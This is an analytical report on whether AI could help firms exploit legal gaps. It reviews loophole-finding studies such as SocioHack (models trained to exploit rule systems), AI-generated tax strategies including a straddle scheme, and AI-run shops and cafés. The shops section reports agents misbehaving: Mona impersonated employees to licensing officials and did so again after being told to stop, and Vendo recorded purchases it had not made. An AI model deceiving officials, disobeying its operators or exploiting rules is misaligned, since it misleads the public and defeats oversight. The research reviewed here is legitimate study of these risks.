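Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real rules, including the American rule on when company insiders may trade shares and the conditions airlines attach to tickets. People had found loopholes in all of these real rules, and later amendments had closed them. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. They also made 20 systems with invented rules and planted loopholes, then wrote a second version of each in a fantasy setting, such as a magical academy.

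The main model was Qwen3-30B, whose developer, Alibaba, lets anyone download it. Training on a rule system lasted ten rounds, and each round had five steps:

1. Qwen reads the rules, the scoring system and a list of banned loopholes, and writes six plans. Its instructions are to score highly and do not mention looking for loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences from instructions that Qwen cannot see, and calculates a score.
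3. A plan that breaks a ban earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Training makes Qwen more likely to write plans like those that earned more than the group's average.
5. Gemini writes a ban for each loophole that worked and adds it to the list.

In the airline system, a traveler earned one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving. One of Qwen's plans was to book a cheaper flight that continued past the real destination and skip the last leg. The plan included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on without the passenger, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to the booking. Gemini, which also compared the plans with the answer key, matched this one plan to nine of the ten real amendments.

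After training, Qwen's plans matched 61.25 percent of the real amendments, and 90.85 percent of its successful plans matched at least one amendment. Liu and colleagues compared these results with those of three methods that used the same number of plans but no training: sampling all 60 plans at once, prompting repeatedly with a growing list of bans, and combining and altering the best plans.

| Method | Real amendments matched | Successful plans that matched one | Planted loopholes found, invented rules | Planted loopholes found, fantasy rules |
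|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

### How much did training add?

Qwen had most of its ability to find these loopholes before the training. Sampling matched 53.75 percent of the real amendments, and training added less than one match for a rule system with ten amendments. The researchers give no margin of error for this difference, and some of it could be chance. On the fantasy rules, sampling beat training by more than eight points. Liu and colleagues explain that the weaknesses in those systems are concentrated around planted loopholes, which leaves less to discover after the first success.

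Training on the real rules carried over to the invented and fantasy rules. A version of Qwen trained only on real rules scored more than 15 points higher on both sets than versions trained directly on them. But this version was the best of several saved during training, and choosing the best one afterwards inflates its score.

The comparison weakens the claim that training creates the problem, but it may make the finding more important in practice. The sampled plans also came from prompts that asked only for a high score, so a manager who asked an ordinary model for the most profitable plan under a set of rules might get one that uses a loophole without having asked for it.

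Memorization is another possible explanation. Travelers and journalists have written a great deal about skipping the last leg of a flight, and some of that writing may have been in Qwen's training data. Liu and colleagues did not test for this directly, but they point to their results on fantasy rules, where real names and institutions could not provide clues and every method still found more than half of the planted loopholes. That is fairly good evidence that the models did more than recall particular cases. But the planted loopholes belonged to ten familiar types, such as manipulating a count or staying just under a threshold, and a language model had helped to write them. Recognizing a familiar type of loophole in a new setting is useful but easier than inventing a new type.

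On the real rules, 12.8 percent of distinct plans matched no amendment, but nobody established how many of those would work. In the drug-patent system, Qwen's discoveries led first to bans resembling reforms from 2003 and 2013, then to bans resembling bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. The bills were public, so Qwen could have read about them too.

The scores also depend heavily on Gemini's verdicts, which matched the final human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of plans and amendments. The two people who first judged the pairs agreed with each other on only 83, so whether a plan exploits a particular gap is often debatable. Neither Gemini nor the human judges had to decide whether a plan would survive in court.

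The researchers also tried four other downloadable models, all smaller than Qwen3-30B. After training, these matched between 46 and 52 percent of the real amendments. The researchers did not test any closed frontier models, which are among the most capable systems and which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers. They regard the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic damage.

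### Tax strategies

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, asked models about tax avoidance directly and had a tax lawyer's judgment to compare them with. They collected 36 American strategies, mostly from a public list of abusive transactions kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Public sources leave out the details that would let someone copy a strategy, so each one took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and check. The models had three tasks:

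- Judging a strategy: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 called 34 or 35 of the 36 viable without seeing the expert's analysis. When the researchers changed one step so that a strategy could not work, the models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 viable.
- Filling in a missing step: the best models gave an answer equivalent to the real step slightly more than half the time.
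- Devising a whole strategy: given the goals, the facts and the relevant law, o1-preview produced 11 workable strategies in 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7. Both models date from 2024.

No model produced workable strategies consistently, but one strategy from o1-preview appeared to be new. It uses a fund that several people share. The fund holds a straddle, a pair of investments in which one side gains as much as the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund when it sells the losing side for a $100 loss. The other members then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 30 percent, and later that year the fund sells the winning side for a $100 gain. The taxpayer reports a $90 loss and a $30 gain, for a net deduction of $60, although the fund lost nothing.

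The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier example. But tax advisers may have used the idea privately, and a court might reject it. The model's prompt also contained the legal provisions behind a known strategy, so it did not have to find them among the roughly 70,000 pages of tax laws, regulations and rulings that Schneier mentions.

The models' high scores for judging real strategies mean little, because they also approved so many broken ones. They were also poor at grading strategies other models had devised. The three newer models scored between 0.30 and 0.48 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the expert's ranking and 0 means none. All the models in the study are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But unless they are also better at judging strategies, a person using them would still need a tax lawyer to find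 the one strategy in three that works.

### Formal rules, court procedure and the AI Act

A computer can search more systematically if someone first translates the law into code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a small selection of American, Dutch, Irish and EU rules. Their program tried many ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries, license a patent among them and file tax returns. The plans they compared all earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so without loopholes their after-tax profits should have been about equal. But some were far more profitable, and the most profitable group relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions.

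A second program then recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies had used from roughly 2000 to 2020. In this scheme, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the rest of the group. But the researchers had chosen the laws with this scheme in mind. An expert can check every step of such a result, which is harder with a plan written in ordinary language. The main obstacle is translating more of the law, which is slow by hand, and the language models the researchers tried made too many errors.

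Court procedure can also have gaps. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated American lawsuits in which software agents chose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Some agents repeatedly requested documents to raise the other side's costs while making settlement offers, and the rules allowed each step. This is not very surprising, because Badhe rewarded the trained agent for burdening its opponent and penalized it only a twentieth as much for an equal burden on itself. The simulation also used no real court data. Still, delay and cost can decide a real dispute, as Ross Intelligence found when a lawsuit made it hard to raise money.

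People can map gaps without AI as well. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, listed ways in which a company might obey the wording of the EU's AI Act but defeat its purpose. Their three categories would be a useful checklist for any search, human or automated:

- Scope: the company arranges its product so that the act does not cover it, for example by having a person approve an AI system's output.
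- Exemptions: it claims an exception, such as the one for scientific research.
- Categories: it accepts that the act applies but places the product in a class with lighter duties.

The law was too new for them to document much of this conduct, so they relied mostly on older cases. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that did not legally count as genetically modified.

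### Searching many states at once

A firm that wants to expand across the United States has to compare the laws of 50 states and often many cities. Uber and Airbnb needed lawyers for this repetitive reading, which AI systems could make much cheaper. Governments are buying similar tools. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes PolicyNote, which alerts officials to new bills, helps them draft laws and predicts whether bills will pass. Its maker, FiscalNote, says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government.

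Small error rates add up across many jurisdictions. If a system reads each state's law correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 states right only about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Those tests are old by AI standards, and their questions were not simple surveys of state law.

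Reporting a gap that does not exist is a worse error than missing a real one, because a firm that relies on the report may commit a crime, such as transferring money without a license. If the system overlooks a gap in Ohio, the firm only misses one opportunity among several. A sensible firm would use AI to narrow the 50 states to the five most promising and pay local lawyers to check those. This would be much cheaper than having lawyers survey every state, and it would work even if the system were fairly unreliable.

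### Why finding a gap is only the first step

A judge may reject a firm's reliance on a gap in the wording after looking at what the firm actually does, as the EU's highest court did with Uber. American courts can likewise disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. An AI system that reads only the statute will therefore tend to overestimate how useful a gap is.

A gap in the law may not be enough to support a business, even if the legal argument for it is sound. The argument that taxi rules did not cover private cars was publicly known, but most firms lacked the money, the drivers and the willingness to take the legal risk. Better legal search would help more where the rules are obscure and the business needs little besides software, as in finance or tax.

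The experiments also measure a skill that suits regulatory arbitrage better than regulatory entrepreneurship, because none of them tested whether a model could find a gap that could support a service that customers would defend.

### Closing gaps before a rule takes effect

Lawmakers can run the same search on a draft. Schneier noted in a Belfer Center summary of his essay that software companies could use AI to secure their code before release, and Liu and colleagues propose treating new regulations the same way. The results on invented and fantasy rules are probably a better guide here than the results on real ones, because nobody will have written about the loopholes in a rule that does not yet exist. Those results were between 44 and 61 percent, so an agency that used the search would still miss many gaps.

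A drafting error in Estonia shows how a simple AI check could help find gaps in a law. Parliament meant to raise taxes on all remote gambling, but the amendment mentioned only games of skill and left out games of chance. Online casinos would have paid practically no tax in 2026, at a cost of about €2 million a month. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff and the president's office had all missed the error. Luukas Ilves, formerly the government's chief information officer, gave Claude and Gemini the old law and the amendment and asked whether the two texts were inconsistent. Both models found the problem, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, which is based on his own account.

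This was an easy test, since Ilves already knew there was an error and supplied the two texts that revealed it. He then built a tool that checks every draft bill in the Estonian parliament. It reads only the draft, so it cannot reliably catch conflicts with existing law. He also admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic. Officials told him they had still used it to correct mistakes in bills they were working on. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* reports that Italy's lower house has backed a project that checks bills against drafting standards.

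Finding loopholes is harder than finding slips, and someone has to decide which warnings deserve attention. Many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. If checking a suspected loophole took nine hours, as reconstructing a known strategy did, checking 100 would cost about $900,000. That would be worth paying for a tax law that involves billions of dollars, but not for a city's rule on scooters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their strategies with IRS researchers and published only five, to help the tax authority more than taxpayers.

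Closing one loophole can also leave others open. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of their real rule systems, and new loopholes kept appearing. In the system based on federal purchasing rules, Qwen found 46 loopholes while Gemini added 42 bans. Many bans blocked the wording of a plan but left its mechanism intact. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the share of amendments matched. In most of the five systems, however, the highest scores came early, so later loopholes were generally worth less.

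Drafters have to worry about every gap in a rule, because a firm needs only one. But drafters know what the rule is for, and they can change its wording before anyone has built a business on a gap.

AI could also make laws harder to check. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) warns that AI could help legislators write rules for thousands of special cases and hide favors among them. A law that long could contain many provisions like the cutoff dates in Tesla's exemptions. Legislators who arranged a favor have no reason to search for it, so journalists and rival firms need to be able to search too. They can in Estonia, where parliament publishes draft bills in a form that anyone's software can read.

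## How much faster could an AI-run organization carry out the strategy?

An AI-run organization could do much of the desk work for a launch in days instead of weeks, but it would still have to wait for banks, insurers, officials and legislators. The total time saved therefore depends on how much of the schedule is spent waiting.

### Work and waiting

| Step | Work that AI could shorten | What the firm still waits for |
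|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Reading and comparing statutes | Local lawyers' checks and officials' answers |
| Incorporation | Filling in forms | The registry and, in some countries, a notary |
| Software | Writing and testing code | App-store review |
| Marketing | Making advertisements, answering customers | People deciding to try the service |
| Licenses | Preparing applications | Inspections, background checks and hearings |
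| Bank accounts | Collecting documents | Identity checks, sometimes in person |
| Insurance | Comparing quotes | An insurer willing to cover a new risk |
| Physical assets | Ordering, hiring and scheduling | Delivery, building work and available workers |
| Lobbying | Drafting bills and letters | Meetings, votes and elections |

If the steps follow one another, the total time is

total time = waiting time + (working time ÷ speed-up)

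Suppose a launch takes 12 months, nine of which are spent waiting. If AI does the other three months' work ten times faster, the launch takes 9.3 months, which saves less than a quarter of the time. If only three of the 12 months were spent waiting, the launch would take 3.9 months with the same speedup.

How long founders wait to incorporate a company varies widely by country. According to a 2025 commentary in Fortune, incorporating takes ten minutes online in Estonia, but it can take weeks in Belgium, partly because founders have to meet a bank in person, and months in Greece or Italy. The commentary argues for less bureaucracy, so its examples may be unusually stark. Even so, an AI system that fills in forms instantly would save little time in any of these countries.

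Legal research is easier to speed up. *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes systems that look up statutes and check whether they apply in a given jurisdiction on a given date. Commercial products already monitor new regulations. But many of these systems leave the final decision to a person.

Lobbying depends on the political calendar. Texas legislators normally meet only in odd-numbered years, so after a statewide ride-hailing bill failed there in 2015, Uber and Lyft had to wait until 2017 for another chance. An AI system could have redrafted the bill in minutes, but the companies would still have had to wait for the next session.

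A firm that launches without permission skips the wait for a license, which is often the longest delay it would face. Waiting for banks, insurers and app stores is harder to avoid, because the firm needs their services to operate.

Faster preparation also doesn't increase the number of users a firm has when the first ruling arrives. Response time starts at launch, so if two firms grow at the same rate, one that prepared for a week will have no more users two years after launch than one that prepared for a year. The faster firm does gain a lead over competitors and the ability to prepare several launches at once.

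AI would help more against regulators if it made the firm grow faster after launch or slowed officials down. Slowing officials down may be easier, because AI systems could produce objections and appeals very cheaply, and this kind of delay helped Uber in Poland.

### What AI-run businesses have done

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude ran the shop as an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them metal cubes below cost.

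Newer models and better tools improved the results. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks by the end of the second phase. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering customers, though this led to higher prices and longer waits. People still approved purchases and stocked the shelves.

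The agents also made legal mistakes. They were about to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeping agent offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave another agent, Luna, $100,000 to run it. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

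The shop is losing money, though accounts differ on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, which would mean a loss of $40,000. One of the shop's clerks said, "It's almost like I'm running the store."

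Andon Labs' café in Stockholm tested how an AI agent deals with officials. The agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet contracts and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. It also hired two baristas and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks.

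Mona's seating application went through a police website that did not require Sweden's usual electronic identification. The police returned the application for revision because the agent had drawn a plan of a street it had never seen. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. Deceiving officials to get a faster answer could easily lose a firm its license.

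In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Willison (2026) objects that such experiments take time from officials and suppliers who never agreed to take part. If many AI-run firms filed applications as poor as Mona's, officials would fall behind, and every applicant would wait longer.

Skyfall AI, another start-up, buys existing businesses for an AI system to run. In July, PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described Skyfall's plan to buy one company and try to double that company's revenue. By November the system was running three, according to Stanciuc's *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026). One business's monthly revenue had risen 127.7 percent since the purchase, while another's was still 3 percent below its starting level. Three businesses over a few months are too little evidence to judge the system, especially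 without similar human-run businesses for comparison. But buying a company can save time, because it may already have customers, staff, insurance and a bank account.

None of these businesses is known to have tried regulatory entrepreneurship. Andon Labs' founders say they have no plans for a chain of shops, and their agents applied for ordinary permits under existing rules. But in September the company announced that it would let other people use its software to run businesses, starting with a waiting list, and one of those businesses could try the strategy.

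### Launching in 50 states at once

This example compares two hypothetical firms, one that enters one American state a month and one that enters all 50 on the same day. Each firm starts with 1,000 users in a state, doubles that number every three months and loses $3 per user per week, as in the earlier examples.

| | One state a month | All 50 at once |
|---|---|---|
| States entered in the first 12 months | 12 | 50 |
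| Users after 12 months | about 73,000 | 800,000 |
| Losses over 12 months | about $3.4 million | about $42 million |
| Warning for the last state | 49 months | None |

The simultaneous launch gains about 11 times as many users in the first year as launching one state at a time, and it gives no warning to officials in states the firm would otherwise have entered later. If the firm goes one state at a time, even the Texas legislature will have held at least two regular sessions before the firm enters the last state.

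But it also costs 12 times as much, and the firm can't use what it learns in one state to prepare for the next. A badly drafted contract could break the law in dozens of states before anyone noticed. The firm would also have no favorable law to show other legislatures, whereas Uber and Lyft could point to California's 2013 rules when they asked other states for similar ones.

AI agents may also struggle to manage so many launches at once. Before a conference in 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists gave orders to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that agents are very good at a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A firm could run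 a separate agent for each state, but if they all used the same model, they might make the same mistake. Anthropic ran into this problem when it appointed a second agent to manage its shopkeeper, since both ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

A nationwide launch can also provoke a single national response. Kalshi, which is run by people, offered its sports contracts across the country from the start. Most states now oppose it, and one Supreme Court ruling could settle the dispute for all of them. Entering a few friendly states first would have given the others less reason to unite.

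Officials can respond only to what they know about, and they sometimes find out slowly. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on September 10. A firm whose users doubled every month would have grown almost sevenfold in that time. Unlike the agent, which was not selling anything to the public, a firm that wants customers has to advertise, so officials should usually notice it sooner, although they may not know how much of it an AI system is running.

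### Who answers when an AI system decides?

The risk of personal criminal liability deters at least some founders. An AI system cannot go to prison, so the threat has to deter the people who own it, direct it or profit from it.

Existing law applies to many of them. An owner who tells an AI system to commit a crime is as responsible as one who tells an employee to do so. Some offenses also require little knowledge of the law. Under the federal statute that Binance violated, people can be guilty of running an unlicensed money-transmitting business even if they did not know they needed a license.

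Managers can be guilty of a few offenses even when they delegated the decision. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over food that rats had contaminated in one of its warehouses. Park had left the cleaning to subordinates, but he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was only $250, and the rule applies mainly under public-welfare laws, such as those on food and medicines.

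Most serious crimes require proof that a particular person knew or intended something. An owner who tells an AI agent to expand as fast as possible and never reads its messages may not know that it is breaking the law. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to show that the owner suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. They may have better evidence than usual, since an agent's instructions and messages can leave a detailed record.

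Human oversight also works only if someone checks the right decisions. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent at the shop Andon Market describes making dozens of decisions a day and consulting a "Board" when it runs into problems. A board that hears only about problems the agent recognizes would not have heard about the onion contract.

The simplest solution is to make a person or an ordinary company responsible for whatever the system does. Andon Labs formally employs the people who work in its San Francisco shop, so they can sue the company if they are not paid. A law could require every AI-run business to name a person who is legally responsible for its violations. But a firm might then pay someone with little money or influence to take the blame, so the law would also have to hold responsible the people who control the firm or receive its profits.

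### Companies without human members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that a company might operate without any human owner. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common type of American business whose owners are called members. Bayern's method has four main steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
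2. The company's operating agreement requires it to act as a software system decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company could then own property and sign contracts as a legal person while the software made its decisions, so the software itself would not need legal rights.

The main legal objection is that state laws generally do not let an LLC continue without members. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Two LLCs could also own each other, so that each always has a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's interpretation in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and thought courts would be unlikely to accept it. A legislature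 could also settle the question by requiring a human owner.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought such companies were possible. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that they would suit criminals because there would be nobody behind them to punish. He also expected governments to be slow to ban them, since many governments compete to register companies.

Practical obstacles may matter more. American banks have to identify a person who controls a company before they open its first account, and a company with no members cannot name an owner. It could hold cryptocurrency instead, but landlords, insurers and most employees would expect ordinary payments. The company would not be held back by a founder's fear of prison, but it would struggle to raise money, because investors normally want a share of the ownership.

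### AI agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a different restraint in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Developers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to. The law would give the agents duties but not rights or legal personhood. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry most about "AI henchmen", which would carry out illegal orders that a human employee might refuse, and consider the proposal especially important for agents that work for governments.

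AI agents that follow the law would partly restore the restraint that disappears when AI systems replace employees. Such an agent would not help customers hide their location, as Binance did, or keep a service running in defiance of an injunction. It might also refuse to send misleading messages to a licensing office.

Gray areas are harder because the law is often uncertain, and an agent that refused whenever a plan might be illegal would be useless to many honest businesses. If it refused only clear violations, it would still help a firm launch on an aggressive reading of the taxi rules. It could instead refuse when a court would probably rule against the firm, but that requires predicting rulings well, and AI models have been poor at judging whether tax strategies work. A strict agent would also refuse to break unjust laws, including the segregation laws that Hughes thinks people were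 right to defy.

Current agents show that willingness to obey the law is not enough. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana for Fortune's journalists, even after one of them presented a forged letter of authorization. But Anthropic's agents saw nothing wrong with the onion contract because they missed an obscure law. The proposal also needs enforcement, since a firm could otherwise choose a model without these limits, perhaps one it can download and modify.

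### Why AI may change little

One reason to doubt that AI will make much difference is that Uber was already faster than most regulators. Its main difficulties were recruiting drivers, raising money and winning political fights. A human-run company can also use AI for research, programming and marketing, so letting AI make the remaining decisions may save little time. Faster growth also stops helping once a market is full, as in the earlier example of a firm that fills a city in nine months.

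Private companies can also cut a business off much faster than a legislature can. The journalist Evan Ratliff created HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely with AI agents. LinkedIn banned all of the agents' profiles, most of them quickly, according to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). In August 2020 Epic deliberately broke Apple's payment rules in its game *Fortnite* and urged players to protest. Apple removed the game from its app store the same day.

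Uber could keep operating in a city that had told it to stop, but it gave way to Apple. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had threatened two years earlier to remove Uber's app because it secretly identified individual iPhones. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, complied. Without Apple, Uber would have lost millions of customers. Banks and card companies have similar power over any firm that takes ordinary payments.

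Courts can also act within days, as the Hamburg court did with UberPop. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders before a full hearing. An AI-run firm would gain nothing from its speed if a competitor had a lawsuit ready on the day the firm launched.

These limits are strong for ride-hailing or banking, but weaker for software that people can use in a web browser without paying. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months without needing drivers or an app store. Four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block the service there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. OpenAI had human managers, so growing that fast did not require an AI-run company.

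## Would people defend an AI-run organization politically?

People would probably defend an AI-run organization that paid them or gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere, but no one is known to have done so yet. The closest evidence comes from people who work for AI agents, users who protested when OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model, and experiments in which AI systems tried to change people's minds.

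### Income

Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts stood to lose money if regulators restricted the companies, and they would have lost just as much if an AI system had managed them. But owners who use AI to save on wages will employ fewer people, so fewer workers will speak up for them. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm have had only a handful of employees between them.

AI agents can also hire people for single tasks. On the website RentAHuman, workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. AI agents can search these profiles, and both agents and people can post jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that the site had 303 public job listings on February 20, 2026, while its homepage claimed 12,049. One listing can ask for many workers, which may explain much of the gap. Neither figure shows how many people finished a job or got paid. Someone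 who earns $20 from one errand has little reason to campaign for the site.

Workers' support can also fade, as it did among New York's Uber drivers when competition cut into their fares. An AI-run firm would face a similar problem if it kept automating its workers' tasks.

### Useful services

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power suggests that politicians should hesitate to restrict it. Yet American voters became hostile to the AI industry in 2026 even as many of them used its products. One likely reason is that few politicians were proposing to take chatbots away. A law that requires safety audits barely changes the service, so users have little reason to oppose it. Users can also switch to a competing chatbot in minutes, whereas passengers in a city that banned Uber were left with taxis.

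Customers would be more committed to an AI-run service if they had no affordable alternative. Utah's experiments with legal services and automated prescription renewals are partly intended for such people. A patient who could no longer renew a prescription cheaply might complain to a legislator, whether a person or an AI managed the company.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many users liked its warm style. On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the option to use the old model. After an outcry, OpenAI brought it back within 24 hours, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

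Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days and found that users had relied on GPT-4o for both work and companionship. About 27 percent of the posts showed attachment to the model and 13 percent showed dependence on it for work, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026). About half of the posts that described the model change as forced also demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common in both groups.

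*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked in February, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and then declined. Wu used a language model to classify the posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Because the posts all come from a protest hashtag, they leave out users who did not mind the change.

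OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that free users could not choose it and that ChatGPT often switched people to GPT-5 automatically, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters that month. In May, fans paid to show a birthday video for the model on a screen in Times Square, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* (2026). By October, some campaigners were asking OpenAI only to promise not to delete the model, and ITHome reported that the company had not replied.

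The protests won users about six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI says users' feedback also shaped the personality of later models. But the main petition had only 23,930 signatures after about 18 months, fewer than Uber collected in Illinois in an hour.

These users were protesting against the company that owned the model, so their attachment to the model did not make them the company's political allies. In Wu's sample, 29 percent of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or fair treatment. Some of these people might welcome a law requiring companies to give long notice before retiring a model. Their anger would help a company only if officials took the model away.

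Users' attachment also depends more on which model they talk to than on who runs the organization. An AI-run company that rents its model from a developer could lose its most devoted customers when the developer replaces that model.

### Persuasion

An AI-run organization might try to persuade people who have no stake in it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade others. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something nonpolitical.

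| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for the coached round and practiced against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

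The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

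In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger, which few people would do for a company's political campaign.

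Changing people's opinions does not necessarily lead them to act politically either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking to an AI system raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the experiments found no evidence that the AI's effects on opinions and on behavior were correlated. A company could therefore persuade many people and still get few of them to act.

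If a firm has 100,000 users, 5 percent of them agree to such a conversation, and the effect on signing matches the experiment's, the firm would gain about 1,000 signatures. Those would be useful, but signing a petition is easier than calling a legislator or changing one's vote, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion has a similar effect on either.

None of this requires an AI-run organization. A company with human managers can use the same chatbots, and so can its opponents.

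### Real and simulated support

AI can also create the appearance of support by generating messages that no real person chose to send as their own view. A letter written with AI is still genuine if the sender holds the view and chose to send it.

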